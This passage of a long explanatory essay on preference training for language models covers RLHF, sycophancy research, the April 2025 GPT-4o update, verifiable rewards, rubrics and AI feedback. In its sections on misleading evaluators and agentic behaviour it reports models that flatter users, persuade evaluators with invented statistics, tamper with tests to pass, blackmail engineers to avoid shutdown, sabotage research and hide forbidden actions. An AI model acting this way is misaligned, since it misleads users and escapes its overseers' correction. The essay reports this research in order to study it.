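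Benchmark averages can also hide a change for the worse. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrongly deferred to users, and later training with verifiable rewards didn't undo it. Delta-learning pairs contributed more to the increase than pairs judged by a GPT model. Answers that differ in general quality evidently differ in other ways too, and the policy learns those differences as well.

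### New abilities or better selection?

The exact solution to the RLHF objective only reweights the reference policy's answers, but the reweighting can be large. About 6.2 nats of KL divergence are enough to raise an answer's probability for a prompt from one in a million to one half. Many researchers conclude from the exact solution that preference training selects among existing abilities and adds no new ones, but for a user, regularly getting an answer that almost never appeared before is a new ability.

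Sampling sets the tighter limit. PPO can only reward answers that the policy writes, and in 10,000 attempts the policy has about a 1% chance of writing a one-in-a-million answer. But training can make a rare answer more likely by improving the steps that lead to it. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the policy gets each right 25% of the time, so that it completes all ten about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the policy will complete the full solution 35% of the time. Whether this counts as selection or learning depends partly on how those terms are defined.

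A second argument for the selection view comes from small fine-tuning sets. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of comparisons, and as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43%. The researchers proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

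A thousand examples can't contain much knowledge, so LIMA is good evidence that a pretrained model already has a lot of it. It is weaker evidence about how much RLHF adds, because LIMA and DaVinci003 came from different pretrained models and nobody trained a matching version of LIMA on comparisons. More training could also improve a model even if a little training already helps a lot.

Benchmark results are consistent with LIMA's claim about knowledge. None of the DPO models that Ivison and colleagues trained on 14 preference datasets moved more than about a point on factual questions, while the best gained over 8 points on truthfulness and on following instructions. Format can affect scores even more. During *Olmo 3*'s development, training on text with special chat markers cut one maths score from 49% to zero, mainly because the model reproduced the markers and the automatic grader could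 no longer read its answers. The developers removed the markers but kept examples of instructions and worked reasoning in the final part of pretraining. These examples raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7. A base model like this has already had some of the training that LIMA added, so comparisons with it can understate what such examples teach.

The sharpest dispute about selection concerns verifiable rewards and centers on *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A base model with a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt would solve about 5 of them on the first try and 99 within 100 tries. If reinforcement learning raised that chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowered it to zero on the other 40, the model would solve about 54 on the first try but only 60 within 100 tries.

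Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that the trained models in several families did better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

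One reply is that a base model given enough attempts can guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if a language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems however many attempts they allowed. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and usually found at least one with sound reasoning.

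Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the original model failed on every attempt and the trained one succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some maths problems that it could already solve, pass@k at large $k$ stayed flat or fell. Reinforcement learning can apparently expand the range of problems a model can solve, or leave it the same or narrower, depending on the task and on how long the model is trained with a correct reward.

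RLHF training rarely runs that long, because the learned reward becomes unreliable first. Selection therefore describes RLHF better than it describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the match with best-of-five at ByteDance fits this description well. Selection also leaves unwanted abilities in place. When Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

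## Do the trained models do what people want?

A win rate measures how often people chose a model's answers, usually after a few minutes of reading. But people can choose an answer that misinforms them, and a model that pleases them in a chat may behave badly when it carries out a task. Researchers therefore have to check whether the answers people chose are accurate, and test the model in situations its annotators never saw, to find out whether RLHF gives people what they want.

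### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after the same challenge. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

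To look for a cause, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the workers' choices on new pairs about 71% of the time, roughly as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which answer the workers chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

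Optimisation can make a bias of that size much larger. Suppose agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement is then worth 0.24 points of reward. If the reference policy agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and the answers are otherwise equal, the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective agrees 24% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 74% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. The bias in this example comes from the annotators' labels, not from an error in the reward model, so a more accurate reward model would learn it too.

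Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared its scores for a correction and for a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. The persuasive answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

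Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so the test measured whether they could recognize a persuasive falsehood rather than whether they liked being told they were right. The test was hard because each false answer was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

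In a further experiment, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and had a reward model choose one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would still have chosen one about 25% of the time, evidently because none of the samples was truthful. The reward model's ranking therefore accounts for the other 50 percentage points. It chose more truthful answers when the researchers put a request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation, so part of the problem was the standard it applied.

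Optimising against this reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Best-of-N sampling reduced two of the three kinds that Sharma and colleagues measured, while two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

### Persuading people who want the right answer

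Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied people who were trying to find the right answer and had no prior belief for a model to flatter. In a reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, 10 programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

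The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They based this on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

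| Reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' judgments became less accurate than chance. The evaluators did not put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

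Before reinforcement learning, the models often defended wrong answers with arguments that were irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent and used convincing invented statistics or selective quotations. The programs they wrote became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

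The researchers also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning therefore caused the problem only when the reward was flawed. In the programming task, the flawed reward closely imitated how people check code in ten minutes, and an even closer imitation would have rewarded many of the same wrong programs. A more accurate reward would have solved this only if accuracy meant agreement with the full set of tests. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues explain more generally that training cannot favour a valid proof over a fabricated argument if a flawed evaluator gives both the same score.

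The cause of the failure is less clear in the reading task, where either people's judgements or the reward models trained on them could have caused it. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, so giving annotators more time may not be enough. A stronger policy would also have defended fewer wrong answers, though the remaining ones might have been harder to spot.

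Developers may not notice this kind of failure, since they read the same persuasive answers. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity, but on their own models it was hardly better than guessing. A similar method had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it began releasing in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

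The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed to the problem, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

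A modest change in weights could have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main reward and 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. The flattering answer's total score is 0.1 points lower than the candid one's if the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, but 0.2 points higher if it makes up 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would, after training, give the flattering answer 27% of the time at the 30% weight and 88% of the time at the 40% weight.

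User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update because of the users' reactions. The thumbs reward and the user trial had the same weakness, because both recorded what people thought of the model before they had much time to see how its advice turned out.

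In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. If that diagnosis is right, the failure came from the labels and the weight OpenAI gave them, and a reward model that correctly predicted every thumbs-up and thumbs-down would not have prevented it. Feedback collected later might have helped, because by then people would have known how the model's advice turned out.

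### Sycophancy in newer models

Pleasing annotators is too simple an explanation for the sycophancy that researchers still find. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families, covering every available stage of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every version with later training. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This is hard to defend as open-mindedness, since an objection should count for less when the model has better grounds for its answer.

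The later training included SFT, so preference data isn't the only possible source of this habit. But training on that data can make the habit worse, as DPO did with Olmo 3.

A low score on one test of sycophancy may also be weak evidence about other kinds. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed kinds across 948 situations in which a user put social pressure on a model. A classifier reading only the model's answers identified the kind correctly just 57.8% of the time. But the three kinds could be distinguished perfectly by the model's internal activity from its fourteenth layer onwards, and they relied on different parts of its circuitry. A treatment for one kind could therefore leave the others unchanged.

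Still, developers can reduce sycophancy once they have a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, while largely preserving general ability. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each.

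Choosing the right measure of sycophancy is still difficult. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways in which researchers define sycophancy for testing, and criticised the field for not studying whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Users who object to an answer are sometimes right, so a model trained never to change its answer would reject valid corrections.

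### From chat to acting on someone's behalf

Preference training carries over to some new situations, as InstructGPT's did to French prompts and to new annotators. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. With no training on news, those models also wrote summaries of news articles that were nearly as good as the human-written reference summaries. In all these cases the model was still answering a request, and a person could read and judge the result.

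In agentic tasks, a model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email or a code editor. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the RLHF had worked.

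In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated a comparable gap in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They now think the main problem was that nearly all the data meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Such data had been enough while people mostly used the models to chat.

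They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, and training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar tests. If the explanation is right, labels and a reward model that were perfect on every chat prompt might still not have prevented the misbehaviour.

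### Examples of good behaviour and reasons for it

The obvious remedy was to train models on scenarios like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept the answers in which the AI declined. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these answers and on several alternatives, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in tests.

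| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same cases with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an AI behaving well had only a small effect. The examples worked much better when the answers also explained why the unethical option was wrong. Examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though they were less like the tests. The model trained on them also did better than models trained on test-like cases in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic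 trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from the tests, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

The researchers also tried using the reward model from RLHF to select the test-like examples. This worked even worse than selecting them with a prompted language model, apparently because the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such settings. A more accurate reward model would help, but only if it were more accurate on agentic cases.

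Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Their results fit this conclusion. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. But the rewriting could have improved the answers in many ways besides their reasoning, and the results don't separate these effects. Most of the experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, though the researchers report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

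In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values, which suggests that even perfectly accurate labels for the fine-tuning examples don't determine how a model will behave in other situations.

Models can pick up some misbehaviour before any reward model scores their answers. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through SFT but not reinforcement learning. They traced its blackmail in the same fictional scenario largely to the teacher model that wrote its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the behaviour, while deleting the prompts did not. Something in the teacher's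 other answers evidently passed the behaviour on, though Engels and Nanda don't yet know what.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a gloomier view in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often fails to generalise well, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect only a narrow range of contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because training on advice can reduce blackmail in a fictional office without preventing misconduct in a long hacking exercise. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests could miss harmful behaviour in other scenarios.

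### Are preferences the right target?

Most of these failures count as failures because people would have chosen differently if they had known more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection by rejecting the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, and with it the idea that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences.

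They argue partly that a preference leaves out the values behind it. Someone who picks a blunt answer over a gentle one may care about honesty or may just be in a hurry, and these reasons would lead to different choices in other situations. They also argue that some values may have no common scale. Someone deciding between a career in music and one in law may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make it the better choice, yet for many people it wouldn't. A single reward score cannot represent this, because when two options score equally, any improvement to one must put it ahead. Finally, a theory of how to satisfy preferences does not establish which ones deserve to be satisfied. For example, a user may sincerely want help harassing a neighbour.

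Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. People already judge many professionals by the standards of their role. For example, a doctor who prescribes useless antibiotics on request satisfies the patient's preference but does the job badly.

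Defenders of RLHF can accept much of this and treat comparisons as evidence about a standard instead of as the target. On this view, a vote for a persuasive falsehood is a measurement error. InstructGPT's annotators already did more than report their tastes, since they had instructions about what a good answer was. OpenAI took a similar position after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, writing that user feedback is critical to its decisions but that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly.

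On this view, a reward model that predicts 75% of votes may be worse than one that predicts 70%, if it gained the extra five points by learning people's mistakes. Somebody also has to decide which votes are mistakes. That is easy for a question about rice production, where there are records to check, but much harder when someone asks for comfort after a bereavement or advice on leaving a marriage. A developer that overrules people's choices in those cases may be correcting an error or substituting its own values for theirs, and more comparisons of the same kind won't reveal which.

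## What replaces human comparisons when people cannot judge the answer?

When annotators can't tell which answer is right, collecting more of their comparisons won't help much. Developers have therefore based rewards on programs that check answers, language models that judge them, and written criteria and principles. Researchers have also tried to make people better judges and to train strong models on labels from weaker ones. People still influence the reward in all of these methods, though often less directly.

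### Answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on maths, coding and logic problems without any human judgement of its answers. The model, which had not been through SFT, wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program rewarded final answers that matched a known one and code that passed prepared tests, with an extra reward for marking off the reasoning in the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

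DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because its researchers had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken more compute and complicated the process. They set the KL penalty at only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point, which would risk overoptimisation with a learned reward.

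However, the reward covered only the final answer and the format. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The added reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

Rewards for correctness also did little for ordinary chat. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the later journal version, give scores before and after each stage of R1's training:

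| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 59.0 → 74.0 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 77.0 → 73.2 |
| Final mixed stage, with some preference rewards | 78.1 → 79.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use language models to compare chat answers. DeepSeek also relied on a language model, rather than directly on people, for the helpfulness reward in the final stage. It trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs labelled by its own DeepSeek-V3, which it prompted in Arena-Hard's format. Some of the gain on Arena-Hard may therefore come from training on judgments similar to the benchmark's. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

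Policies can also cheat a program that grades them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, describes policies that tried to cheat on coding tasks taken from public repositories by looking up the published fix online, searching the repository's history for it, or tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, removed later changes from the history and restored the test files before grading. Microsoft also had a language model monitor the policy's work, and people reviewed the cases the model flagged.

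A program can also count the wrong thing. Reflection AI, an American company, penalised its model Beam for using unnecessary tokens. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports a warning from the company's chief technology officer that a model trained with a naive penalty learns not to solve the task at all. Suppose a solution earns 1 point and every thousand tokens loses 0.01 points. If the model solves a hard task 10% of the time and uses 20,000 tokens per attempt, trying earns 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 points on average, while giving up immediately earns about 0. Reflection's remedy was much more reinforcement learning, which can raise the success rate until trying earns more than giving up.

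Verifiable rewards thus depend on somebody's judgement of what to check. People wrote much of the software behind Microsoft's coding tasks, but it was hard to turn into reliable tasks. Only 265,617 of 4.87 million candidate problems (5.5%) passed the company's checks, which were largely automatic.

### Training a judge to reason

No program can check most advice or fiction, so developers use generative judges, which they train much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The judge writes several critiques of the same two answers, each ending in a verdict. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label in the preference data and 0 if it doesn't. Many of the labels still come from human comparisons, but developers don't specify the reasoning the judge should use to reach them.

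A judge with only two possible verdicts can easily be right by luck. If it judges 40% of pairs correctly by sound reasoning and guesses on the rest, it will be right 70% of the time, and 43% of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Those guesses earn the same reward as sound reasoning. On maths problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, guessing on the other 60% would add only 0.06 percentage points to its accuracy.

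Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared AI judges' critiques with the human explanations in HelpSteer3. They found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. In maths, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

Their remedy was a bonus for correct verdicts whose critiques made the same main points as a human's. The human critique was essential because GPT-5 mini could not reliably judge critiques alone. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, it correctly judged whether a critique was sound only 49% of the time unaided, but 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a person's.

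The bonus improved the judge, but by less than the paper's summary reports. The summary lists an average accuracy of 64.8% for a 7-billion-parameter judge with the bonus and 61.6% without it. The seven scores listed for the judge with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points. The difference between policies was clearer. A policy trained with this judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge and lost 39%, averaged over four language models as evaluators.

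Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without a human critique. Giving the bonus only to pairs with a human critique had worked worse than giving no bonus. A follow-up, *EnGRICH* (2026), uses human critiques for 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs.

Developers can supervise more of a judge model's work if it divides its verdict into smaller decisions. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the judge lists criteria, decides which answer is better on each, and then picks a winner. Training it only on the final choice raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. After this training, the judge's choice of winner seems to have influenced its decisions on the criteria.

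The researchers then trained a small model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the final verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model's judgments. They also guided the judge towards good criteria during training. The judge's accuracy rose to 76.7% on final verdicts and 65.8% on individual criteria, measured against evaluations derived from human feedback. But most of the extra supervision came from a 397-billion-parameter language model, not from people.

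### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. For the bear story, the criteria might be that the bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. A judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria the story meets, sometimes with more weight on the important ones. The florid story without the journey home would get two thirds of the marks, or full marks if the rubric's author forgot that criterion.

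Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of work, so developers often have a language model do it. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, found that this can make a judge worse. Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 50.6% with rubrics it had written itself. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, barely changed on average, but the average hid large differences between domains. The last column shows its accuracy with a different kind of guidance, written once for each domain:

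| Domain | No guidance | Own rubric for each prompt | Reusable guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1% | 65.0% | 84.4% |
| Focus | 88.6% | 87.4% | 92.3% |
| Maths | 70.7% | 73.5% | 84.7% |
| Precise instructions | 45.0% | 56.7% | 76.1% |
| Safety | 68.0% | 60.9% | 96.4% |
| Average | 68.3% | 68.7% | 86.8% |

Rubrics helped most with precise instructions, where the prompt supplies the criteria. They made results worse on safety and factuality. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures, the rubric left out an important criterion in 34% of cases and was misdirected or too rigid in 24%. Yue and colleagues say this happened because the model wrote each rubric from the prompt alone, before seeing the answers. It is hard to list in advance every mistake an answer might contain.

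A language model produced the reusable guidance from 100 labelled comparisons in each domain. It proposed several procedures for judging, kept those that best reproduced the labels, and added principles for particular situations. The researchers tested the result on other items from the same benchmark, so part of the gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions, especially in safety, where the right label often depends on a policy about when to refuse. A developer who shares that policy would want the judge to learn it, but the gain might not carry over to a developer with a different policy.

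Human preferences can also enter through the model that writes the rubrics. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a model for emotional support conversations, rewarding it when its rubric gives the preferred answer a higher score than the rejected one. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on machine-written rubrics for 1,204 health questions and used experts' rubrics only afterwards, to grade the model's answers to 500 other questions. This test can show whether the machine-written rubrics miss something the experts care about, but only if the experts included it in their own rubrics.

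Microsoft AI found that judges worked better when they graded style as having no, minor or major issues than when they used a finer scale or a rubric for each prompt. The company argues that a coarse scale lets the judge interpret the standard sensibly and gives the policy less to exploit. Rubrics also tended to make answers longer and more heavily formatted, so it penalised answers whose length fell outside a normal range for the prompt.

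### Written principles and AI feedback

Principles can cover far more situations than a rubric for one prompt. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a short list of principles. The model criticised its own answers and rewrote them to fit the list, and the researchers trained it to imitate the rewritten versions. Then a language model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices became the preference data for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

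The human contribution to harmlessness shrank from thousands of labels to a page or so of text. Anthropic's later constitution for Claude also explains the reasons behind the behaviour it asks for. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that rewriting training answers to fit that text can change behaviour substantially. But a principle such as "be honest" doesn't specify how to tell a frightened patient about a poor prognosis. How the model applies the principle there depends on what it learned from pretraining and from earlier human feedback.

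AI feedback doesn't need a constitution. DeepSeek-V3 judged open-ended answers during its own training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Taking a majority vote of six judgments raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%, though voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that AI feedback is much cheaper than human annotation, but that AI judges tend to favour their own answers and can change their verdicts depending on the order of the answers. When DeepSeek labelled pairs for R1, it had the judge assess each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the results. That should reduce the effect of order, but it does not reduce the judge's bias toward answers like its own.

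### Helping human judges, and learning from weak ones

A developer can also keep people as judges and give them help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out mistakes in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. The model caught more bugs than paid human code reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless, which suggests that annotators would have corrected many wrong labels if someone had shown them the errors.

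The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. Pairing them keeps a person's judgement in the reward, but the person has to be able to check the model's criticism. Checking is easier for a bug, which a test can expose, than for a dubious legal argument.

What if people can't check the work even with help? In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI simulated this by having a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those partly wrong labels. Then they measured how much of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels this closed:

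$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. The large models recovered a substantial share of the gap on many language tasks, but usually only about a tenth when they learned to predict people's preferences between ChatGPT answers. In this example, a tenth would mean 62% accuracy.

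A strong model can do better than its supervisor if the labels draw on a distinction it has already learned, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Annotators' preferences may be a less obvious distinction, which would make the model less able to correct wrong labels. In line with this, recovery improved when the researchers first trained the large model on the conversation text without preference labels. But the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, including noise in the human labels that set the ceiling.

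Later results are more encouraging about policies than about reward models. In the delta-learning experiments, training on pairs of answers from two weaker models improved a stronger one. The method relied on the fairly safe assumption that the larger of the two weak models usually writes better answers, so no weak judge had to evaluate a strong model's work. The small model that judged single criteria for Chen, Zhao and colleagues also helped to train a judge twice its size, although it had learned from a far larger model. Neither result shows that people could supervise a system whose work they can't evaluate.

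### Where the computing power goes

Reinforcement learning used to be a small final step. In a December 2026 lecture, Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the GPU-hours that developers spent on pretraining and on reinforcement learning for the same model:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
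| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

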